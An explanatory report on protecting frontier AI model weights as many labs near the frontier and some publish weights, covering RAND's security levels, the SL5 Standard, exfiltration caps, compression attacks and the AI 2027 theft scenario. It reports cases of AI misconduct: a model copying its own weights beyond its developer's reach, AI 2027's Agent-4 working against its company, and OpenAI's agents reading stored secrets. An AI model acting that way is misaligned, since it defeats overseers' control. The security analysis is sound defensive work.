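# Protecting AI model weights when many labs are near the frontier and some publish their models

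## Model weights, threat models and how concentrated the field is

Model weight security is the branch of computer security that tries to keep unauthorized people from obtaining the central file of an AI model. Much of the planning assumes that one, two or three companies have models far ahead of everyone else's, so the theft of a single file would have strategic consequences. That assumption fits late 2026 badly, because several companies have models of similar capability at the frontier and others publish free, downloadable models that trail the best by months. Under those conditions, how useful a protection is depends on who the thief is, what they would gain, and what they could have obtained without stealing.

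### What the weights are

A large language model converts text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of stored numbers called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. During training, the developer's computers run the model on an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved its predictions. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses certain requests. The same set of weights therefore holds both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse to explain nerve agents.

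Training a model's weights is expensive. A study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how developers could secure their weights cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars each.

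What comes out of all this spending is a file, and copying a file costs next to nothing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest model as "3T-class", which is to say roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight that makes three terabytes. An ordinary hard drive holds that much, and a one-gigabit connection carries it in just under seven hours. (The bulk is some help to the defender too, as RAND points out, since very large transfers are easier to spot and to block.)

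Stealing a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of developing it. Reproducing the weights without theft would require the data, the chips and the training techniques the developer has accumulated. By RAND's account, someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is the structure of the calculation that uses the weights. An engineer could memorise it, and a thief might infer it from how the weights are structured. Running a three-terabyte model takes a cluster of data-centre chips, so a thief's ability to use stolen weights depends on access to hardware. Developers cannot simply keep the weights offline, because paying customers expect the model to be available at all hours.

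### Holding the file and renting the model

A closed model is one whose weights the developer does not release. Customers use it through an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests), and it runs on servers belonging to the developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call such models "open source", but this usually overstates their openness because most of their developers don't release the training data and training code. Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of access, from no outside access to unrestricted publication of weights, data and code. The most important step for security is the one at which outsiders can get a copy of the weights.

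When customers rent access to a model, the developer handles every request and can screen questions and answers with separate filter programs, keep logs, close an account, repair a flaw for every customer at once, or switch the model off. The developer loses these controls over a copy held by someone else, because the filters run on the developer's machines and are not part of the file. The copy keeps the refusals the model learned in training, which are part of the weights, but the new holder can undo them by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as cheap and easy, and adds that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safety training by accident while adapting it to something harmless.

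A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that fine-tuning has less harmful knowledge to restore. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. A company that plans to keep its model behind filters has less reason to accept that loss than one that knows strangers will have its weights. So a stolen closed model could well be more dangerous than a published model of the same general ability.

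Anyone who has the file can also run the model on private machines, where no provider reads the requests, and can keep it permanently. Hugging Face, the main website on which developers publish models, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but copies stored elsewhere survive and nobody can force an update on them. Licence terms are a weak safeguard too. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use that Meta's licence expressly forbade. Someone with the file can also search it for weaknesses that carry over to similar closed models.

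Honest users want open weights for much the same reasons. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December, it said customers had asked to run a model on their own hardware or customise it with their own data. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server would want open weights, as would a university group that wants to study a model's internals but cannot afford to train one.

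Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, writing a year and a half earlier, counted at least one and arguably two leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are compatible because a leak by someone with legitimate access is not a break-in. Neither rules out thefts that the victim never noticed or never announced.

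### Threat models and the harms at stake

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what harm would follow. A criminal gang after ransom money tries well-known tricks and moves on if they fail. A disgruntled engineer already has authorized access. An intelligence service can spend years on an attack, recruit staff and tamper with hardware before delivery, so a measure that stops the gang may not slow the service. RAND says that discussions of commercial companies often leave out high-priority state operations, and argues that AI developers must take them into account. According to Bengio and colleagues, some developers publicly commit to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment.

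Any threat model for weights also rests on the assumption, easily left unstated, that the attacker has no simpler way to get the same thing. Whether this is true depends partly on which of the four harms that matter here is being considered.

Criminals or terrorists who want help with a pathogen or a cyberattack mostly need a model that is good enough, and they gain little extra from having the best one in the world. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But once a freely downloadable model is good enough for this kind of misuse, stealing a closed one adds much less to the danger.

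A rival state that steals a frontier model (one of the strongest that exist at the time) gets within hours what its own laboratories might have needed months or years to build. It can then use the model for espionage, weapons research or training its next model. The gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than what the state already had, so a state with strong laboratories gains less than a state with none.

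Faster racing means that developers, or the governments behind them, cut testing and precautions because a competitor is close. Theft can cause this by erasing a lead that its owner had meant to use to proceed more cautiously. Ordinary competition can also cause it, since five laboratories within weeks of each other would be under pressure to hurry even if all of them had perfect security.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Bengio and colleagues class this as a malfunction, separate from malicious use. Protecting the weights matters here because switching a system off requires control of every running copy. A developer holding the only copy has that control, but nobody does once copies have spread. The same report observes that a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial constraints that push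 established companies towards care. In the most worrying case, which a threat model limited to human thieves would not cover, the attacker is the model itself, copying its own weights to a machine outside the developer's reach.

### Three kinds of field

In a concentrated field, one to three developers hold models well ahead of everyone else's, and none of them publishes the weights. In a many-lab field, many developers hold closed models of nearly equal capability. In an open near-frontier field, developers also publish the weights of models close to the frontier.

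Having many labs near the frontier and having open releases change the security problem in different ways, though people tend to treat both as signs of the same loss of exclusivity. More labs means more targets. Suppose, for illustration, that each lab with a frontier model has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* labs loses its weights is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 10% for two labs and about 34% for eight. The real figure for eight is likely to be higher, because thieves choose their targets and will go for the most careless. Excellent security at one company therefore does little for the world if an equally capable company has poor security. Stolen weights still keep most of their value when there are more labs, because outsiders have nothing comparable.

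Open releases reduce the value of stolen weights by supplying a free substitute. A thief now gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available for download, and that difference shrinks with time. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. If the lag is six months and a thief steals a closed model two months after it reached its level, the theft gives a four-month head start. That may be worth a great deal to an intelligence service in a crisis, but it is worth little to a fraudster, who can download a slightly older model in an afternoon without risking prison for theft. In the limiting case, where the developer has made the model public, RAND notes that there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of it.

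The number of laboratories near the frontier and the publication of weights can change independently. Ten laboratories could all keep their weights closed, or a single dominant one could decide to publish. Better security, or fewer laboratories, would reduce the number of easy targets for theft but do nothing about a published model that can serve as a substitute. Rules on publication would address that substitute without reducing the number of easy targets.

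Whether developers are "nearly equal" depends on the capability measured. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, relaunched its main index in October, models from five different developers took first place on at least one of the nine component tests. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led a test of work in a computer terminal about a week before Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights, but it was far behind on scientific work. Open-weight models can be near the frontier on one capability and not on another, so a threat model has to name the capability it is about. On hacking, which matters to most of the protections in question, Barry finds that open-weight models are six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

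### Released models and internal ones

All such comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A laboratory normally finishes a model before it sells access to it, and may keep a stronger one for its own staff, for further testing or because it costs too much to serve. Moonshot AI, for example, first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers in October, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Before the October release, only the company had the model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) dates each open model against the first public closed model with the same score, but warns that laboratories may have reached those scores earlier in private.

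The hidden stage, before a developer releases a model, matters for theft in all three kinds of field. An open-weight model can match every model on sale and still be weaker than a developer's internal models. Public measurements of the lag therefore give only a minimum for the gap between open weights and the strongest models in existence. A thief with state resources would naturally target the internal model. That model should be easier to isolate because it does not need to be connected to millions of customers, but the researchers who build it want to use it every day, and outsiders cannot judge how well the developer guards a model they can only guess exists.

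### The field in December 2026

Many labs are now near the frontier, and on most general measures so are some published models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On GDPx, a test of commercially valuable work, GPT-6.2 Astra comes first, according to Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026). Among published models, Raschka ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro highest, with Amazon's Ergo the best from the United States. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the Kimi weights are on Hugging Face for anyone to download.

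Most Chinese laboratories release their weights, according to *Two Loops* (USCC, 2026), a paper from the commission that advises the US Congress on China. American companies have recently started publishing weights again. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, credits Meta's Muse Spark Open and Beam, from the start-up Reflection, with roughly halving the gap between the best American and Chinese open models in October. But Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think the Chinese government is moving towards a system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models face a security review, and the most sensitive models stay inside the country. If that happens, and American companies do not release models to replace the Chinese ones, the field could go back to having many labs that keep their weights closed,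 and stolen weights would regain much of their value.

### Eight cases

Eight cases show how protections and assumptions hold up as the field changes. RAND's scale of security levels, designed for a field with few, valuable targets, tests weight security itself. The scenario *AI 2027*, in which China steals the leading American model, and the dispute over whether one national project would be safer than many laboratories both concern what theft would lead to. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 help measure how long a lead lasts. A competitor can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. The distillation campaigns against Anthropic's Claude test the defences against this.

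The other four cases concern what developers and governments do around the weights. Anthropic restricted access to its best model, Claude Mythos, and the question is how much time this gave defenders. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tests monitoring, which covers only hosted models. OpenAI's release of its gpt-oss models tests safety checks before publication, in particular the practice of judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and tools allow. The last case returns to Kimi K3 and the chips needed to train and run it, since controls on computing power may still have some effect on a model after its weights are public.

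## RAND's security levels and the threat model of a few valuable targets

Most discussions of weight security use the SL1 to SL5 scale from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Several AI companies had by then promised to protect each model in proportion to its danger, but RAND found that their policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. An outsider could not tell whether a company's idea of good security would stop a foreign intelligence service or only a hobbyist.

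RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report lists the ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and groups the defences by the attacker they should stop. It covers only very valuable weights that their owners want to keep secret, and leaves out models whose weights don't need protection, including published ones.

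### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's 38 attack methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code on the company's machines, stealing passwords, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The remaining four are eavesdropping on networks and equipment, entering buildings, compromising suppliers, and using people who have been bribed, extorted or planted as job applicants. The physical attacks range up to armed break-ins and military takeover.

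Attackers have already used most of these methods somewhere. RAND looked for a real case of each, but relied on the judgment of several experts to include a few of the most advanced, because no public evidence was available. The experts also agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the evidence is weakest for the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop.

RAND then scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score roughly estimates how likely a single operation is to bring the attacker closer to the weights at an average technology company with only basic security. The risk should be lower at a well-defended lab, but it will be higher at a lab that faces dozens of attempts a year. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states, and RAND suspects that many companies have not considered them.

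Strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and gives each class a matching security level. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it. RAND's sequel, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the same classes.

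| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, fairly frequent software updates |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
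| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Copy-resistant software between staff and weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four independent layers |
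| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

One more theft usually costs a state much less than the budgets suggest, because its intelligence service has already paid for its tools and can reuse them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, but give top priority to only a handful of operations.

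SL1 and SL2 are largely good practice for any technology company. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 covers insiders, mainly by reducing how many people can access the weights and limiting what they can do with them. Researchers run the model through a restricted software interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

At SL4, the lab builds its most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One such protection is confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a protected area while computing on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

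RAND defines SL5 in weaker terms than the other levels. Systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attackers. RAND wrote that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It was particularly difficult to serve customers from a completely isolated network.

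RAND did not intend the levels as a certificate, because a company could tick every item and still be insecure, or protect itself well by different means. The analysis mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. A lab's weights would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use state power against it. This exception matters more as more countries have frontier labs.

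### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. It was produced by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025 and whose 100-person technical group includes security engineers from frontier labs. By 2028 or 2029, the task force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within six months of choosing to.

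The design places "weight enclaves" inside a larger network that has no link to the internet, though it can join several sites over encrypted lines. The enclaves hold the machines with direct access to a protected model. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Researchers cannot program interactively there. Hardware at the boundary limits the rate of outgoing data, so even a thief who defeats every other defence cannot get all the weights out in an acceptable time. Transfers too large for this limit must be moved on encrypted drives.

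The draft borrows its building requirements from the rules for rooms where the US government handles secret intelligence. The rooms have radio shielding and double-door entrances, no wireless devices, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve certain operations on the weights.

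The AI chips have to protect the weights from the computers that house them. Data should arrive encrypted, become readable only inside the chip, and leave encrypted. Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues report that part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and that commercial suppliers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

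The first version concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because these take longest. A lab cannot quickly turn a finished data centre into a shielded one. Security features in chips take years to develop, and a customer who asks for them after the design stage has to wait for another generation. If a lab starts planning only when it has a model worth a billion-dollar theft, these protections will not be ready in time.

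Three of the draft's open questions could change the whole design. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data that a sophisticated attacker has planted to corrupt a model. If long-distance links between buildings cannot be secured, a lab may have to give up training one model across several data centres, or find a very different way to do it.

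Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a lab close to fully automating its own AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This focus on internal use partly avoids the difficulty with paying customers, since the SL5 network supports training and internal use and contains nothing open to the public. It also means that SL5 mainly protects a model before release. Once the company copies the weights to internet-facing servers, a thief can target those servers instead.

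### Where the labs stand now

Nobody outside the companies can place them on RAND's scale with much confidence. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their security private, because attackers could use them. The companies' published commitments are the next best guide.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes ASL-3, the security standard that Anthropic set for its more dangerous models. ASL-3 covers attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. This corresponds roughly to SL3 and falls short of SL4. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect weights from state-level theft. The paper also criticises Anthropic's policy for not giving a measurable threshold for sufficient protection, so the target is somewhat vague.

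The most careful labs are probably somewhere around SL3. Any lab is unlikely to have reached SL5, since a task force that includes the labs' own engineers is aiming for 2028 at the earliest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already follow the practices at the lower levels. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers lack the classified intelligence about threats that governments have. A company may therefore be defending against outdated attack methods without knowing it.

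### Slowing a theft down

SL4 and SL5 limit outgoing data to cap how much a thief can take. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper about compressing text, notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 300 days to take a three-terabyte model.

Slowing a theft helps because it gives the defender more chances to notice. If the defender has a 2% chance of detecting the thief on any given day, a five-day theft goes undetected about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), but a 100-day theft only about 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

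*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) showed that thieves could compress weights much further than defenders had assumed, which could cut the time for a theft from months to days. The experiments used fairly small open models, so the exact gain for a frontier model is uncertain, but the finding still weakens any defence calibrated to the full size of the file. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary.

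Defenders can use compression too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* notes that text generally compresses better than weights do, so a lab could set a much tighter output limit and still get useful answers. In one proposed arrangement, the strongest model answers questions in only a few bits, and a weaker model outside turns those answers into full text. That might suit internal research better than a busy commercial service. RAND's experts had already argued heatedly about output limits in 2024. Some called them very useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

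Brown and colleagues favour a forensic watermark, a fairly durable hidden mark in the weights that shows where a stolen copy came from. It is cheap and could deter a company that hoped to sell the model as its own, but it would do little to deter an intelligence service that runs the model in secret.

### Research secrets are harder to guard

A lab's techniques may be worth stealing as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a way to clean training data, a training method, or a trick for running a finished model faster. They extended RAND's security levels to these insights with the help of 20 experts and listed 44 attack methods. Six of the methods are new, mainly because people can talk about insights.

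From SL2 upwards, the weights are kept on servers, not laptops, but an insight may be in code, documents, chat messages, slides and the heads of everyone who uses it. Many engineers could explain a training method from memory, which they couldn't do with three trillion weights, and a cap on outgoing data would not stop them. The experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees. They worried most about people, especially staff who give something away in casual conversation.

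The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that nobody learns more than the job requires. At the second level, staff informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third level adds written access lists and codewords, and the fourth separates the compartments with encryption. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The company also confines all work on insights to approved sites and restricts travel, and some staff may live on the premises.

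These measures interfere with research more than weight security does. A researcher can often run experiments without being able to copy the weights, but AI research depends on combining ideas from different areas, which compartments are designed to prevent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. They take no position on which insights should be secret, and note that publishing some would benefit science.

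When labs are close in capability, stolen techniques become more valuable relative to stolen weights. A lab whose model is nearly as good as its competitor's would gain little from the competitor's weights, but it might gain a lot from a method it had failed to find. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A competing lab has the chips, data and capable engineers needed to use the technique, unlike a criminal gang.

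Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab that learned everything known to a competitor four months ahead would gain the equivalent of roughly 40% more computing power (2^(4/8) ≈ 1.41). That would be a considerable advantage for a lab that cannot buy more chips because of export controls. If algorithms now improve faster than they did up to 2023, the same four months are worth more.

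However, secrets also don't last as long in a crowded field. Competitors working on the same problem may find the same answer independently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks. Published weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. When rivals are close, an insight probably keeps its value longer than a particular model does, but a lab should not expect most of its secrets to last for years.

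### The record of thefts and breaches

Judging by public reports, frontier model weights have been safer than the threat model might suggest. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, and two serious security incidents at leading labs in October 2026 are not known to have exposed weights.

The first was at OpenAI, where staff found an audio recorder behind a conference-room television on 30 September. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times, although the engineer did not have permission to use it. OpenAI dismissed the engineer and said it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. The criminal complaint does not explain what the recordings were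 for. A microphone in a meeting room is well suited to capturing research secrets, though it cannot copy a model's weights.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that AI agents from the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the data were limited and came only from IT, sales and personnel systems, and that weights, source code and customers' conversations were safe. It said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had blocked the access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating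 the implications for national security.

Anthropic's account, if accurate, is moderately good news for weight security, because a break-in to peripheral systems did not lead to the core ones. It is less reassuring about research secrets, which accumulate in chat messages and meeting transcripts, among other places. A breach does not require an outsider, either. International Business Times reported in *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) that in the summer OpenAI's own agents got into the company's systems and read hundreds of stored secrets.

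The public record is almost certainly incomplete. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew about had never become public, and most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. The two October incidents became known because someone found a device and because Cathedral reported its own break-in, but an intelligence service that had copied a model would not tell the owner.

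### What the case for SL5 assumes

SL5 is worth its cost only if losing the weights would do enormous damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage" and make racing worse. That could happen only if the victim is years ahead, few others have comparable models, and nobody is giving away a near equivalent. All three conditions hold in a concentrated field, but in December 2026 none of them clearly holds for models on the market.

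A top-priority operation can take years, so a model that outsiders can match within months will be out of date before such an operation finishes. A state would therefore do better to seek lasting access to the lab than to steal one model's weights. This makes SL5 look more useful again, because a state with lasting access could take every new model as it appeared and stay at the frontier without doing the research.

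When several labs have equally capable models, a state can target one with weaker security instead of one at SL5. A standard operation of up to $10 million could be enough against a lab at SL3, so the state may not need a billion-dollar one. The leading states can run more than 100 standard operations a year. With eight similar labs, raising all of them to SL4 would probably do more to prevent a state from getting frontier weights than raising one to SL5, though SL5 would still protect that one lab's lead.

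Freely available models are the strongest objection to SL5, but they do not refute the case for it, because Thiergart and colleagues mainly want to protect internal models, which may be well ahead of anything public. If automated research allowed a lab to turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one, the frontier could again belong to only a few labs, and a theft at that point could decide who led. Their case therefore depends on how AI develops, which cannot be determined from the present market.

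Some of SL5's protections would be useful even to a lab with no lead over its rivals, because they should also make it harder for an enemy to corrupt a model or sabotage research. Much the same measures would help stop a model from copying itself out of the lab, though the draft leaves defences designed specifically for that to later versions.

Another objection is that the money would be wasted. RAND's experts disagreed deeply about what it would take to stop the strongest attackers. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or impossible. If the pessimists are right, a lab that adopts SL5 will slow its own research without preventing such an operation from stealing the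 weights.

That slowdown matters more when competition is close. If strict security slows a lab's research by 10%, then after a year the lab is 1.2 months behind where it would have been. A company with a two-year lead would keep nearly all of it, but a company two months ahead would lose more than half its lead, possibly to a competitor with worse security.

Imperfect security still makes theft rarer if it forces a state to use one of its few top-priority operations instead of one of its hundred standard ones. A physical cap on outgoing data, if set low enough, can also limit what the state gets once it is inside. So although the pessimists may well be right that a determined state would eventually get in, these benefits seem large enough to justify SL4 at any lab with a strong unreleased model, even when many labs are near the frontier.

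The task force wants labs to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting so that they could activate SL5 within six months. It is not asking them to run SL5 today, for which the argument is much weaker. Most of the early cost is money, and researchers can keep working much as before until a lab has a model worth the disruption.

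## Stolen weights in AI 2027 and the debate over one project or many

Published models are good enough for most criminals. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. But a government trying to build the next frontier model may want an unreleased model that does much of the work of AI research.

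The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project scenario from April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. It describes their best guess of events, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises. They warned that the part set in 2027 was much less certain than the part before it.

### How the theft plays out

The scenario's leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. China's best company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Early in 2026, several public models, including an open-weight one, match the best model OpenBrain has released. OpenBrain's advantage is the AI its own researchers use. Agent-1 lets them improve their algorithms 50% faster than they could without AI, and Agent-2, which arrives in January 2027 and which OpenBrain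 does not release, triples their speed.

Chinese intelligence thinks it may be able to steal the weights only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. It has to choose between taking Agent-1 and waiting for something better, at the risk of waiting too long. It waits, and takes Agent-2 in February 2027. (Russia tries as well and fails. Its spies already steal research secrets, but these are of little use to a country without a serious AI project.)

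How much the theft helps China depends on its chips. DeepCent first has to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By August it has trained the stolen model further but is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. China has 10% of the world's total by then, and OpenBrain alone has 20%.

OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer but does not prevent the theft. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. China loses its last spy in OpenBrain in August and has to train its own models from then on.

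The theft matters most in September, when OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company and wants to stop using it. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. With its earlier six-month lead, OpenBrain could have stopped for a whole season and still been ahead. DeepCent never overtakes OpenBrain, but the theft takes away the time OpenBrain needed to deal with a dangerous model.

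### Why two months could matter

A model that speeds up research helps its owner build a better model, which speeds up research further. *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the scenario, gives this as the reason a lead of about six months would start to matter more in 2026. By August 2027, AI multiplies the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research by 25 and DeepCent's by 10. At 25 times the normal pace, OpenBrain makes just over four years of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months.

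The same process quickly makes stolen weights outdated. Agent-2 is tripling research speed when China steals it, and six months later OpenBrain has a far better model. A thief therefore needs the chips and researchers to keep improving the model, which rules out criminal gangs and most countries.

Leads might not compound like this. The multipliers apply only to algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI researchers cannot speed up in the same way, so a tenfold gain in algorithmic research means only about a fivefold gain overall. IFP, an American think tank, acknowledged in August 2026 that if useful training data ran short, for instance, fully automated research might only keep progress on its present course, which would leave a two-month lead at two months.

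Even so, IFP expects foreign adversaries to prioritize stealing a model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use it to train their own models. It also thinks well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal weights. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have forecast full automation by 2028. AI research is already partly automated. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo estimates that AI roughly doubles the speed of programmers at the leading companies, while Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold in April. Both figures are for coding, which is only part of research.

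A made-up example shows why theft could matter even if the thief has far fewer chips. Suppose lab X has a model that automates 90% of AI research and would need another eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts. Its rival Y has a fifth of the computing power and would need about 40 months even with X's weights, so X ought to win easily.

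But neither side knows these times for sure. Because of the theft, X cannot rule out that Y will get there in five months, and Y has similar fears about X. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to go slowly, so both hurry. If the weights had been safe, Y would have needed at least a year to build a comparable model, and X could have counted on 17 months instead of five. X could then have spent more than half its computing power on safety, and would have had a year longer to negotiate.

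The reply is that a lab may need enormous data centres to get from a model that automates research to one that could cause a global catastrophe. If so, a thief without them could not do the same, and X has less to fear. One difficulty is that an automated researcher would probably be set to work on more efficient training methods, which would reduce the computing power the thief needs by an unknown amount. The reply seems convincing for a thief with very few chips, but much less so for China, which has several large AI companies and perhaps a tenth of the world's AI computing power.

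### How much of this needs a lone leader

Agent-2 would be worth stealing even if OpenBrain had four equally advanced competitors, as long as none of them published a similar model. The motive for theft therefore does not depend on the field being concentrated.

The belief in AI 2027 that a thief will get only one chance depends on there being a single leading lab. If there were five suitable labs, a thief who alarmed one could try the other four, unless the government protected them all at once. The American response in the scenario also relies on having a single company to guard. One contingency plan would take data centres from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. That would be far more contentious if the companies were equals.

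OpenBrain's ability to pause depends mostly on having no close American competitor. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld, 2026) reworks the scenario with two American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. China still steals Agent-2, and the government now has to send security staff to three companies. None of the three wants to slow down, because it would lose to the other two. The theft adds less pressure in this version because domestic competition has already left little time for caution.

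Events have partly followed the original scenario. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and that the scenario's estimates of China's lag and computing power still looked about right. But they saw no sign that China had merged its AI companies, as it does in the scenario from mid-2026. Without a merger, a stolen model would probably help China less, because the chips to run it would be divided among competitors. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached SL3 on RAND's scale, because neither was secure against AI agents, though they allowed that the weights themselves might be better protected.

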